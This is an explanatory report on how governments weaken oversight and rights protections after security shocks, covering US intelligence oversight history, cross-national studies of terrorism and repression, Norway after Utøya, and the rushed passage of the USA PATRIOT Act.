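# Rollback of oversight and safety commitments under national security pressure

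## What counts as a rollback of oversight

A rollback of oversight weakens the rules that limit those in power, or the bodies that check their compliance. Governments have often made such changes during wars and after attacks. The best-known modern case followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, Schneier and Cohn (2026) argue that those attacks led to a shift across the American government, from wiretapping individual targets to tapping the internet backbone and collecting telephone records in bulk.

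A commitment is a rule that a government or company sets for its own future conduct. A rule that police must get a warrant is a commitment because it binds the state that made it, unlike a speed limit, which binds drivers. The state can usually repeal such a rule. Commitments appear in constitutions, treaties, statutes, executive orders, policies and contracts.

Oversight is the review of people in power by others who do not answer to them and who have access to information and some means of correction. A reviewer whom the agency can dismiss, or who sees only what the agency chooses to show, provides much less oversight. Senator Frank Church, who led the 1975 inquiry into American intelligence agencies (U.S. Senate Historical Office, *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*), said that an earlier committee with the same job "never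 really watched the dog" (Levin Center, *Portraits in Oversight*).

A security shock is an attack, a war or a newly perceived threat that suddenly raises demand for protection by the state. The threat need not be real, because a government that expects an attack comes under much the same pressure whether or not it is right.

Finally, a change counts as a rollback only if it weakens or removes a protection or commitment already in place. In a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, Ozer (2025) argues that 11 September derailed efforts to strengthen American privacy law for the digital age and also undermined existing protections. Only the second effect is a rollback. A reform that fails in committee may harm citizens as much as a repeal, but counting it would mean guessing what a legislature would have done without the security pressure.

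### Five forms

A government rolls back oversight openly when it repeals a rule. President Jimmy Carter's Executive Order 12036 set new guidelines for intelligence agencies in 1978. Ronald Reagan revoked it in 1981, his first year in office, and replaced it with a more permissive order.

An exemption keeps a rule in force but excludes some people or activities from it. For example, the Privacy Act of 1974 governs the files that federal agencies keep on individuals, but agencies engaged in law enforcement can exempt themselves from its rules, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's guide *The Privacy Act of 1974*. Congress included this option in the original Act, so the option itself did not weaken the Act's protection. An agency weakens that protection when it uses the option to exempt another set of files.

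Reinterpretation happens when officials or courts change how they read a rule without changing its words. The Privacy Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without that person's consent, but allows disclosure for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the information. According to EPIC, agencies have stretched that phrase to get around the limits on sharing.

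Non-enforcement means that nobody acts on breaches of a rule, even though its meaning is undisputed. The CIA's 1947 charter denied the agency any internal security role and was still in force in December 1974, when the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the agency had been spying on anti-war activists for more than a decade.

The last form of rollback is disabling the body that enforces the rules. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how American presidents have done this to regulatory agencies by leaving posts empty, appointing no permanent leader, moving money elsewhere, loading staff with busywork or attacking the agency's reputation. Richard Nixon withheld funds, and Ronald Reagan's administration deliberately understaffed agencies. Repealing a particular rule, by contrast, usually requires public procedures, can be challenged in court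 and is fairly easy for the next administration to reverse. An agency that has lost its experts takes years to rebuild, and there are few legal grounds to sue over the loss. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) applies the same account to the opening weeks of Donald Trump's second term. Both papers cover regulation in general rather than oversight of security agencies, but a watchdog also depends on staff, money and leadership.

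In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue that whether opponents of a rule prefer quieter forms to open repeal depends on two variables. These are the strength of the veto points, the institutions whose consent a rule change requires, and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it. Where veto points are weak and discretion is small, Mahoney and Thelen expect opponents to replace the rule outright ("displacement"). If discretion is wide, opponents can keep the rule and use it for new purposes ("conversion"). Where veto points are strong and discretion is small, people add new provisions on top of the old rule ("layering"). If discretion is wide, they let the rule lose its effect as circumstances change ("drift").

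Repeal is displacement, most exemptions are a kind of layering, and reinterpretation is conversion. Non-enforcement and disabling the enforcer fit less neatly, though both resemble drift because the text survives while its effect fades. The theory therefore predicts that well-defended rules will more often be weakened by exemptions and neglect than repealed. It also predicts that strong veto points will make conversion difficult, because whoever can block a new rule can also object to a new application of the old one. The second prediction looks shaky in national security, where those who could object to a new interpretation may never see it.

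The five forms exclude drift, where oversight weakens without anyone deciding to weaken it. One clear example, from Ozer, is that Congress has not meaningfully updated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the main federal limit on government surveillance of electronic messages, since 1986, before the World Wide Web existed. Americans lost protection as their lives moved online, without any official decision to weaken it.

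### What it takes to undo a commitment

Commitments differ in how many people must agree to repeal them. The table ranks six kinds by the formal steps needed for repeal in the United States, starting with the hardest.

| Commitment | Formal steps to undo it | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it | Either house, or 13 states |
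| Treaty | The government gives the other parties notice, often months ahead | Disputed; presidents have given notice without a vote in Congress |
| Statute | Both houses pass a new law and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto | Either house; the president, unless overridden |
| Executive order | The same president or a later one signs a new order | Nobody directly, unless Congress has put the order's content into a statute |
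| Agency policy | For a regulation, public notice, comment and a reasoned decision; for internal guidance, often just a new memo | Courts, mainly in the case of regulations |
| Company policy | The company decides | Nobody, unless a law or contract fixes the policy |

Two of the placements are debatable. A treaty ranks second because other states hold rights under it and its text usually requires a waiting period before withdrawal, but within the American government the president alone may be able to decide to withdraw. A formal regulation can be harder to remove than the executive order ranked above it, because agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how they make rules, and the president does not have to.

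Executive orders are especially easy to reverse. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute sets a general procedure for issuing one. An order that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962 routes drafts through the budget office and the Attorney General, but presidents have skipped those steps without legal consequence. Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on power it delegated, but it has less ability to undo one that rests on the president's own constitutional authority. Presidents can also undo each other's orders. In 1993, for example, Bill Clinton reversed his predecessor's order on the notices that federal contractors post about union rights. George W. Bush reversed Clinton's policy in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Many American rules on artificial intelligence began as executive orders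 or company policies, which are among the easier commitments to reverse.

The ranking measures only how hard a commitment is to repeal. In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt signed the executive order under which the government interned Japanese Americans. Executive orders rank far below the Constitution's guarantee of liberty and due process, the hardest commitment in the table to remove, but this one overrode that guarantee in practice without any amendment to the Constitution.

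### The American system on 10 September 2001

The oversight system that the September attacks strained was about 25 years old and had grown out of scandal. In 1973 the Senate's Watergate investigation found that the executive branch had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable domestic operations. After Hersh's article, the Senate voted 82 to 4 in January 1975 to set up the select committee that Church would chair.

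The Church Committee worked for 16 months and, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents with a staff that peaked at 150. It exposed SHAMROCK and MINARET, programmes in which the National Security Agency monitored wire communications to and from the United States and passed some of the material to other agencies. It also examined COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign to disrupt and discredit groups it regarded as threats to the social order. The targets included Martin Luther King Jr. and elected officials.

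The committee blamed no single party or president. It traced the abuses from Roosevelt's administration to the early 1970s and said they happened mainly because checks and balances "have not been applied". The inquiry continued after a small security shock on Christmas Day 1975, when the CIA's station chief in Greece, Richard Welch, was assassinated outside his home and public attention moved away from the agencies' misconduct. It ended in April 1976 with 96 recommendations. John Tower, the Republican vice-chairman, agreed in a separate statement that Congress and the courts needed a larger role, but warned against restraining the president's discretion in national security more than necessary.

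Congress first created permanent committees to oversee intelligence. The Senate set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, and the House soon followed. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 then required agencies to keep both committees fully informed of their activities. This gave members of Congress a legal right to answers to their questions, though mostly behind closed doors.

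President Gerald Ford signed the Privacy Act on the last day of 1974, weeks before the Senate voted for the committee's inquiry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* (2021) traces the Act to concerns about the illegal surveillance that Watergate had exposed and about computers that could combine everything the government held on a person through a single identifier, such as a social security number. The Act restricts disclosure of personal records, gives people the right to see and correct their own, and sets standards for how agencies collect and keep them. Enforcement is its weak point, and half a century later *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) still lists independent oversight among the Act's urgent needs. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes immigration authorities merging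 facial recognition and social media data with files from the tax and social security agencies, which is close to what worried Congress in 1974.

Congress created stronger oversight for wiretaps. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against warrantless surveillance in a domestic security case and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978)*, implicitly invited Congress to write standards. Congress took six years to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), by 246 votes to 128 in the House and 95 to 1 in the Senate. President Carter signed it in October 1978.

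FISA put intelligence wiretapping inside the country under a special court. The Chief Justice assigned seven federal district judges to it, without separate Senate confirmation. To get an order, the government had to show probable cause that its target was a foreign power or the agent of one. For an American citizen, it also needed signs of a possible crime, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. Foreign intelligence had to be a primary purpose of the investigation until Congress loosened this to "a significant purpose" in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. The judges met in secret and normally heard only the government's side.

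In his report for 2000, the last full year before the attacks, Attorney General Ashcroft (2001) counted 1,012 approved applications, one modified order and no refusals. These figures could mean that the court was a rubber stamp, as critics can argue. They could also mean that officials dropped or repaired weak applications in advance, since every application needed the Attorney General's approval before it reached a judge. The approval rate alone can't show whether the court constrained officials, because it leaves out the wiretaps they were deterred from requesting.

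### When a rollback is justified

A rollback is not wrong by definition. Legislators write rules for the threats they know. The FISA test, for example, requires the target to work for a foreign power. A lone attacker with no provable tie to any foreign group would fail that test however dangerous he was, and a government that asked for power to watch him would have a serious case. Tower's warning that limits suited to quiet years can lead to deaths in a bad one also carries weight here.

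Four tests help to separate a defensible change from a bad one. The first is whether the change was necessary, which depends on whether the old rule really stood in the way of meeting the threat and whether a narrower change would have been enough. The answer can change over time, because a power that was necessary for one purpose needs a new justification when it is used for another. Schneier and Cohn, both long-standing critics of mass surveillance, point out that police and immigration officers now routinely use methods that the government first defended as protection against terrorism.

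One test of whether a change counts as a rollback of oversight is whether the public can read the new rule, even if the operations it permits may have to stay secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 met this standard because the statute was published, although the court it created heard cases in secret.

A change is reviewable if someone independent can examine and correct how officials use the new power. Officials can act quickly and still be subject to review. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and this also captures Americans' messages. In an emergency, officials may start collecting before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved their procedures, but they must submit the procedures within seven days, according to the Congressional Research Service's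 *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024).

Reversibility matters because powers taken in a crisis tend to shrink only partly afterwards, a pattern known as the ratchet. A power that lapses on a fixed date is easier to reverse than one that ends only when the people who benefit from it agree. A change can pass some of these tests and fail others. Reagan's 1981 order, for example, was public and any successor could have revoked it, though people may disagree about whether it was needed.

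The famous cases cannot show whether security shocks regularly lead to rollbacks, because people remember the protections that were lost better than those that survived. When rollbacks do happen, it matters which of the five forms they take, since a defence against repeal may do nothing when an oversight post is left vacant. The remaining practical question is which institutions have kept their commitments under that pressure, and which features of their design helped.

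## Do security shocks lead governments to restrict rights? The measured evidence

Several teams of economists and political scientists have studied the wider record of terrorist attacks, beyond the famous cases. They generally score how well each country's government respected rights in a given year, count the attacks there, and test whether scores fall as attacks rise, after allowing for factors such as population, democracy and civil war. Many of the scores come from the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the U.S. State Department, which coders convert into numbers.

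Most of this work deals with two groups of rights. Physical integrity rights protect people against torture, political imprisonment, disappearance and killing by the state without trial. Empowerment rights include speech, religion, movement, assembly and political participation.

### Killings, disappearances and torture

Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers studied 111 countries from 1982 to 2002 in *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (2010). They concluded that terrorism reduces respect for basic human rights "significantly, but not dramatically". "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce the pattern. According to a summary in Good Authority's *Terrorism and human rights*, all four kinds of physical abuse became more likely, but empowerment rights did not change significantly.

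In earlier estimates by the same three economists, each additional attack in a year was associated with a drop of 0.003 points on a physical integrity scale from 0 to 8, where the average score was about 5. Each additional suicide attack was associated with a drop of about 0.04 points. If the effect stayed constant, a country would have to suffer nearly 300 ordinary attacks in a year to lose one point.

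*Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (Piazza and Walsh, 2009) covered 144 countries from 1981 to 2003 and counted only attacks with an international element. Killings and disappearances increased with the number of attacks, but both results met only the looser of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Torture, political imprisonment and the five empowerment rights showed no clear change. To show the size of the effects, Piazza and Walsh simulated a country at peace and calculated how much attacks would raise its chance of getting the worst possible score.

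| Change in the country | Disappearances | Killings |
|---|---|---|
| From no attacks to 181 in a year, the most in the data | +66 percentage points | +70 percentage points |
| Outbreak of a civil war | +25 percentage points | +39 percentage points |
| From no attacks to the 75th percentile | +0.04 percentage points | +0.09 percentage points |

The last row shows only that a few attacks a year barely change how often a government kills people or makes them disappear. Piazza and Walsh call the 75th percentile a very large increase in terrorism, but more than 95 per cent of their observations had fewer than ten attacks, so the 75th percentile must also be below ten.

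Counting attacks also understates rare catastrophes, since the hijackings of 11 September would count as only a few incidents. When Piazza and Walsh instead counted the people whom terrorists killed, injured or kidnapped, they found firmer links with killings and disappearances by governments, and political imprisonment worsened too. They still found no clear change in torture.

The two teams disagree about torture. Piazza and Walsh offer a possible reason for their result, taken from the political scientist Darius Rejali. He argues that when human rights groups began to monitor torture worldwide in the 1970s and 1980s, many governments switched to methods that leave few marks, such as sleep deprivation. If governments respond to terrorism with more of this "clean" torture, the reports may not record it.

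### Allies of the United States after 2001

In *Human Rights Violations after 9/11 and the Role of Constitutional Constraints*, Goderis and Versteeg (2009) used data on 152 countries from 1978 to 2006. They measured how rights scores changed in the United States and its allies after the September 11 attacks, then subtracted the change in other countries over the same years. The difference is their estimate of how the new threat affected rights.

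Rights protections in the allied countries got worse. Among countries that sent troops to both Afghanistan and Iraq, the chance that a government with the best possible score would keep it fell by 7.9 to 12.1 percentage points in each year after the attacks, depending on the index. Most declines were a single step. Australia, Canada and Germany, for example, fell from the best category on a five-step scale to the second, which covers countries with limited political imprisonment and exceptional cases of torture, while Spain fell two steps.

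The effect was just as strong after Goderis and Versteeg controlled for deaths from terrorism in each country. Sharing an enemy with the United States was enough to lead a government to restrict rights, even without an attack at home.

The decline came mainly from torture and, to a lesser extent, political imprisonment. Killings and disappearances mattered less. This is nearly the reverse of what Piazza and Walsh found, probably because the two results reflect different governments. In Piazza and Walsh's data, the countries that responded to terrorism with killings and disappearances were younger than average and twice as likely to have had a civil war. The American allies started with better records. An established democracy under pressure would plausibly detain suspects for too long or interrogate them brutally, but not send out death squads.

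The damage was greatest from 2001 to 2004, and scores improved in 2005 and 2006. Goderis and Versteeg suggest that this may count against the ratchet. They also point out that many of the new counterterrorism laws were still in force and could lead to further violations. That seems the more important point, because governments may treat prisoners better while keeping the legal power to mistreat them.

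### Civil liberties in democracies

Dictatorships make the averages harder to interpret, because their citizens have few liberties left to lose. Adam and Tsavou (2024), in *Assessing the effect of international terrorism on civil liberties*, therefore reported results for democracies separately. Using data from 1972 to 2018, they estimated how civil liberties would have developed in each target country without an international attack, given its existing trend. They found that civil liberties in democracies suffered for one to eight years after an attack, which they liken to an extended state of emergency.

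That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that empowerment rights do not decline. The separate treatment of democracies, the longer period and the different measure of liberty may each explain part of the difference.

Democracies also differ in how they respond to terrorism. *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (Hunter 2016) examined 48 of them from 1971 onwards. Hunter told Jagwire, Augusta University's news site, that less consolidated democracies took "a definite hit to civil liberties" (*A study in terror*). Some other countries became freer after an attack, which he attributed to citizens noticing that their liberties were in danger. These opposite reactions would partly cancel out in an average across all 48.

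New laws show a much more widespread response to terrorism than the abuse scores do. According to *Wait and see?*, virtually all liberal democracies responded to international terrorism with measures that cut back civil rights. Goderis and Versteeg list examples from after 2001: Canada drafted a 186-page Anti-Terrorism Act within a month, Germany changed nearly a hundred regulations in a single package in 2002, and Australia introduced 40 pieces of counterterrorism legislation by 2008. The number of laws passed doesn't measure the number of people abused, since a statute can weaken a protection years before an official uses it against anyone, and some statutes change little in practice.

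### States of emergency

Governments can also declare a state of emergency, which temporarily gives the executive extra powers, as France did after the Paris attacks of November 2015. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that more terrorist incidents make a declaration more likely. Governments were more reluctant in election years, presumably because they expected to lose votes by declaring one.

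Repression generally rose substantially after governments declared a state of emergency. Further attacks were also more likely in countries already under a state of emergency. This could mean that emergency powers don't prevent attacks, or that governments declare emergencies when they have good reason to expect more violence.

The wording of a constitution also appears to affect how far governments restrict rights. In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare emergencies more often where it is politically easy to do so. After attacks, they also increase repression more where the constitution gives them more discretion in an emergency. As of 2014, 22 of the 83 countries in a sample described in *Freedom of Expression and Terror* (2020) explicitly allowed censorship during a state of emergency.

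States of emergency may also damage democracy itself. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. But leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare an emergency, so the declaration may be partly a symptom of the decline.

### Whether courts and constitutions help

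Goderis and Versteeg also tested which institutions protected rights after 2001. They looked for courts that were independent and could strike down unconstitutional laws. They counted a country's courts as independent if judges on its supreme and administrative courts had life tenure and judicial decisions were a source of law.

In allied countries without independent courts that could strike down laws, the chance of keeping the best score fell by between 8.4 and 12.2 percentage points a year, depending on the index and the definition of an ally. Allies with such courts showed no statistically significant decline. Neither independence nor the power to strike down laws made a difference on its own. The abstract of the later published version (Goderis and Versteeg 2012) still reports the main result.

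An opposition party with enough seats to block legislation made no difference either. Goderis and Versteeg attribute this to legislators' need for votes, which keeps them silent when most voters want to trade rights for security. If so, the strength of a veto point depends partly on whom its holders answer to.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on courts. Goderis and Versteeg left the United States out of this comparison, arguing that rights declined more there because the attacks happened there, not because of its checks and balances. That may be right, but it removes the country where rights deteriorated most in the study, and whose federal judges serve for life and can strike down statutes. The test of judicial independence also favours common-law countries, where precedent binds later courts, so something else these countries share could explain part of the result.

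Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?*, found that neither constitutional protection for the media nor clauses guaranteeing independent judges softened restrictions on press freedom after terrorist incidents. Goderis and Versteeg likewise found that constitutional rights had no effect without courts to enforce them, but in their data independent courts did help. The results may differ because of the kind of harm involved, since a judge can order a prisoner's release more easily than undo quiet pressure on an editor.

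It is harder to say whether a free press restrains governments in turn. Piazza and Walsh cite a 2003 book by Michael Freeman, who concluded that governments are less likely to respond to terrorism with serious restrictions when there is a free press and a separation of powers. They treat such case studies as only suggestive because the cases are few and come from wealthy democracies.

### What the scores miss

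Repression may be a cause of attacks as well as a response to them. In a study of 195 countries, Walsh and Piazza found that respect for physical integrity rights substantially reduces terrorism. Abuse gives people a grievance and makes them less willing to help the police. If abuse causes some attacks, a simple comparison of the two exaggerates how strongly governments react to attacks.

The error could go in the opposite direction for free speech. *Terrorism and the Varieties of Civil Liberties* argues that political liberties increase terrorism, partly because they protect extremists' ability to organise. If so, freer countries would suffer more attacks, which could hide a loss of freedom afterwards and might help explain why several teams found no effect on speech.

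Goderis and Versteeg's design deals with this problem best, because the conduct of the Polish or Portuguese police did not cause the attack on New York. A government that cares little about rights might be more willing to join a war on terror, so Goderis and Versteeg repeated the test using alliances that existed in 2000 and got similar results. Their method still cannot separate the effect of 11 September from the effects of anything else that changed after 2001 in allied countries but not in others.

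Scores worsened whether they were based on State Department reports, which might be lenient toward U.S. allies, or Amnesty reports, which might be harsh toward them. This makes biased coding less of a concern.

Secrecy also makes abuses harder to measure, and the data are thinnest for some of the best-known abuses after 2001. One of the main datasets, by the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards, covers only abuses by a state against citizens on its own territory, so it leaves out foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and secret prisons abroad. Coders of the other main index, the Political Terror Scale, use what its makers call "common sense" about places like Guantánamo, but the half of that index based on State Department reports has no score for the United States, because the department does not report on its own country.

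The most serious gap in these indices for the study of rollbacks is that they measure how governments treat people but not who oversees those governments. None of the thirteen rights in the Cingranelli-Richards data is privacy. The National Security Agency could collect a whole population's telephone records, or a legislature could abolish an inspector general, without changing the country's score for torture, killings, disappearances or political prisoners. If the rollback led to abuse years later, the score would fall only then.

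### Norway after 22 July 2011

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, killed eight people with a bomb at the government's offices in Oslo. He then killed 69 more, many of them teenagers, at a summer camp of the Labour Party's youth wing on the island of Utøya. Relative to population, the attacks killed more people than those of 11 September 2001 did in the United States.

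Jens Stoltenberg, the Labour prime minister, promised that Norway would respond with more democracy, more openness and more humanity, but never with naivety. His government declared no state of emergency. An ordinary court in Oslo tried Breivik and in August 2012 sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which judges can extend. An independent commission that reported the same month mainly blamed the authorities' failure to carry out plans and use resources they already had, which weakened any argument that the police had lacked legal powers.

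*After Utøya* (Wollebæk et al., 2012) compared surveys from before and after the attacks and found that Norwegians' trust in each other and in public institutions had risen. High trust may have made drastic measures seem unnecessary. But trust alone does not explain Norway's restraint, because people who trust the state have less reason to fear how it will use new surveillance powers, which could have made those powers easier to pass.

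Norway did extend its security laws later. In 2013 parliament made it a crime for a person acting alone to prepare a terrorist attack, closing a gap that Breivik's case had exposed. In 2016 it let police secretly read data on suspects' devices, and in 2020 it passed an intelligence law that provided for bulk collection of cross-border communications. The last two came after years of concern about jihadist attacks and foreign states, so they are hard to attribute to the 2011 attacks. Norway showed restraint by acting slowly and through ordinary legislation, but its security agencies still had wider powers by the end of the decade.

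Several features of the attack made restraint easier. The police arrested Breivik the same day and he had acted alone, so no network remained at large to justify emergency powers. He also came from the ethnic majority and had attacked the governing party, which left the public no foreign enemy or minority to fear.

The cross-national evidence partly supports this last explanation. In the earlier estimates by Dreher and colleagues, an international attack affected physical integrity rights several times as much as a domestic one. However, Piazza and Walsh cite a 1994 comparison of six countries, edited by David Charters, that found domestic terrorism led to restrictions while transnational terrorism had little influence. Still, a jihadist attack of the same size would have put much more pressure on Norway to restrict rights.

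### How far the numbers go

Security shocks make rights violations more likely but not inevitable. The typical attack has almost no effect on abuse scores, so a bombing usually does not lead to a crackdown, at least in the form of torture or killing. The large effects come from extreme campaigns of violence or from a threat on the scale of 11 September. Civil war harms rights more than terrorism usually does. In Piazza and Walsh's data, it was associated with worse scores for seven of nine rights, while wars between states had no consistent effect.

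The figures give much weaker grounds for optimism about oversight. Estimates of how much shocks increase physical abuse may be somewhat too high if repression also breeds terrorism, but the data barely cover weakened courts, secret surveillance and understaffed watchdogs. The statistics therefore don't show whether shocks regularly weaken checks on government. Evidence on that has to come from how particular laws changed, who could object at the time, and whether the old limits were ever restored.

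## How fear speeds legislation through parliaments

George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September attacks. It widened the government's powers to search, wiretap and detain. Only one senator voted against it, but the public was much more divided in surveys from that autumn. Those surveys only partly support the common explanation that Congress passed the law because a frightened public wanted it.

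### What fear does to public opinion

*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used a national survey, taken shortly after the September 11 attacks, that asked Americans to choose between security and particular liberties. People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, and people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade them away. In *Negative Liberty* (Russell Sage Foundation), a later book with fuller results, Davis estimates that people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government chose liberty 67 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for people who felt threatened and always trusted it.

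Fear affected people of all political views. Extreme liberals who were very worried about another attack chose liberty slightly less often (64 per cent) than extreme conservatives who were not worried at all (66 per cent).

Davis and Silver also argue that threat and trust reinforce each other, so that fear reduces support for liberty most among people who trust the government. The evidence for this is weaker. In the book's main regression, threat and trust each have a clear effect, but the estimate of the reinforcing effect is smaller than its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero.

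Answers also depended on the liberty at stake. About 72 per cent were prepared to judge people guilty by association, but about 65 per cent chose privacy over wiretapping. Many people had not settled their views. When interviewers asked supporters of detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time, 42 per cent moved towards liberty. Among opponents asked to suppose that detention would prevent crimes, 43 per cent moved towards security.

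Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, terrorism had an average correlation of 0.131 with conservative views, 0.126 with hostility to outgroups and 0.090 with rallying around the nation and its leaders. These small effects would move someone who rates the Republican Party at a neutral 50 out of 100 to about 57.

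Support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties had a somewhat higher correlation, 0.164. But studies that tested exposure to specific attacks found a smaller conservative shift (0.072) than studies that asked people how threatened they felt (0.158). The second figure may be higher partly because people with authoritarian views already worry more about terrorism.

The rally effect came mainly from the United States after 11 September. Studies of those attacks found an average effect of 0.224, against 0.061 for all others. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) report in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* that much of the European evidence for rallies also came from outliers, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The PATRIOT Act therefore passed after an unusually large rise in support for the government, and most attacks would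 produce a much smaller one.

Americans' support for security measures faded in the years after the September 11 attacks. Corning and Singer reviewed more than 100 polls in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*. In May 2001, 33 per cent of Americans said they would give up some personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism. That share rose to 71 per cent after the attacks, then fell to 61 per cent a year later and 54 per cent by May 2006. Support for more monitoring of mobile phones and email fell from 54 per cent in September 2001 to 37 per cent in June 2005. Support for civil liberties dipped again after the London bombings of July 2005.

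New attacks can still shift political attitudes. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2026), in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, found little evidence that Western publics had become less responsive after repeated attacks. A government that wants new powers therefore has more support for a time after each major attack, and a legislature that spends a year on a bill will vote in a calmer climate than one that spends six weeks.

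### How the USA PATRIOT Act passed

The government had sought some of the PATRIOT Act's powers years earlier. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Bill Clinton's administration asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress left them out of the counterterrorism law it passed in April 1996. That August, 69 per cent of Americans polled said they would support stronger security laws even if these reduced privacy protections such as limits on wiretapping, so public willingness was not enough to get the power enacted. In *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), a law professor critical of the Act recalled that many observers saw the whole of it as a collection of proposals that had repeatedly failed before, a description that fits the wiretaps.

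On 13 September 2001, the Senate attached a package of counterterrorism powers to a spending bill after about 30 minutes of debate, according to *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005). Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wanted more time to study the package. On 19 September, Attorney General John Ashcroft gave congressional leaders the administration's much broader draft.

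The House Judiciary Committee spent about two weeks negotiating changes to that draft. On 3 October, after more than six hours of debate, it approved the result by 36 votes to 0 (House Judiciary Committee, 2001). Its members, who ranged from strong liberals to strong conservatives, accepted many of the new powers but set a two-year limit on some.

The full House never voted on that version. The Senate passed its own bill 96 to 1 on the night of 11 October, and House Republican leaders and administration officials negotiated a replacement based on it. The debate in the Congressional Record (2001) shows how little time members had. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, learned at 7 a.m. on 12 October that it would consider a new bill. Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, said his copy was "still warm" from the photocopier. John Linder, the Republican managing the debate, said he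 had asked for explanations of the provisions but had not read them.

Opponents said the replacement bill would let the government use information from illegal wiretaps in court and deport immigrants for donating to groups they did not know had links to terrorism. It also let the new powers run for up to five years before Congress had to review them. The House Judiciary Committee's majority staff replied in *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001) that most core provisions were very similar or identical to the committee's own. Both accounts can be true, because a bill can keep the same powers while loosening the limits on them.

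The House allowed one hour of debate and no amendments on its version of what became the USA PATRIOT Act, then passed it by 337 votes to 79. The two chambers settled their differences informally, without the usual conference committee. The House approved the final text by 357 votes to 66 on 24 October 2001, and the Senate then passed it by 98 to 1. The Congressional Research Service (2001) describes the Act as a merger of the House and Senate bills and a separate money laundering bill. The Act kept a version of the House's time limit, under which several surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005.

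The table shows some of the main changes. The Act also loosened the purpose test for FISA surveillance.

| Subject | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps | Judges could allow them in criminal cases | The FISA court could allow them in intelligence cases too |
| Business records in intelligence cases | The FBI could seek records from a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car hire firms | The FBI could seek "any tangible things" from anyone (Section 215) |
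| Secret searches | Some courts let police delay telling the owner | A federal statute let police delay notice across criminal investigations |
| Grand jury evidence | Secrecy rules generally kept it from intelligence agencies | Prosecutors could share foreign intelligence with them |
| Foreign terrorism suspects | Immigration officers normally had a day or two to decide on charges | The Attorney General could hold certified suspects for seven days before charging them |

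### Why so few legislators objected

If a legislator votes against new security powers and another attack follows, political opponents can point to the vote and the victims, even if the powers would have made no difference. Voting for the powers is much safer, because abuses may stay secret for years and often fall on immigrants or minorities with little electoral influence. Legislators also get little credit for protecting a liberty, since voters don't notice searches that never happened.

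Ashcroft used this imbalance to press Congress. Wong, drawing on an account by Beryl Howell, who worked for Leahy at the time, writes that Ashcroft repeatedly demanded passage without debate or revisions and raised the political stakes of another attack.

The House votes on 12 October fit this explanation. The rushed procedure drew 205 no votes, but the bill itself drew only 79. At least 126 members who voted against the procedure therefore did not vote against the bill. Party loyalty probably explains some of the gap, because parties expect members to vote together on procedure, and some members no doubt thought it was a good bill handled badly.

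The risk to dissenters may have been smaller than it seemed. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, the only senator to vote no, won re-election in 2004, although there had been no second attack on the same scale for voters to blame on his vote. Leahy, who voted yes, later told WNYC Studios that Feingold had perhaps been right "in many ways".

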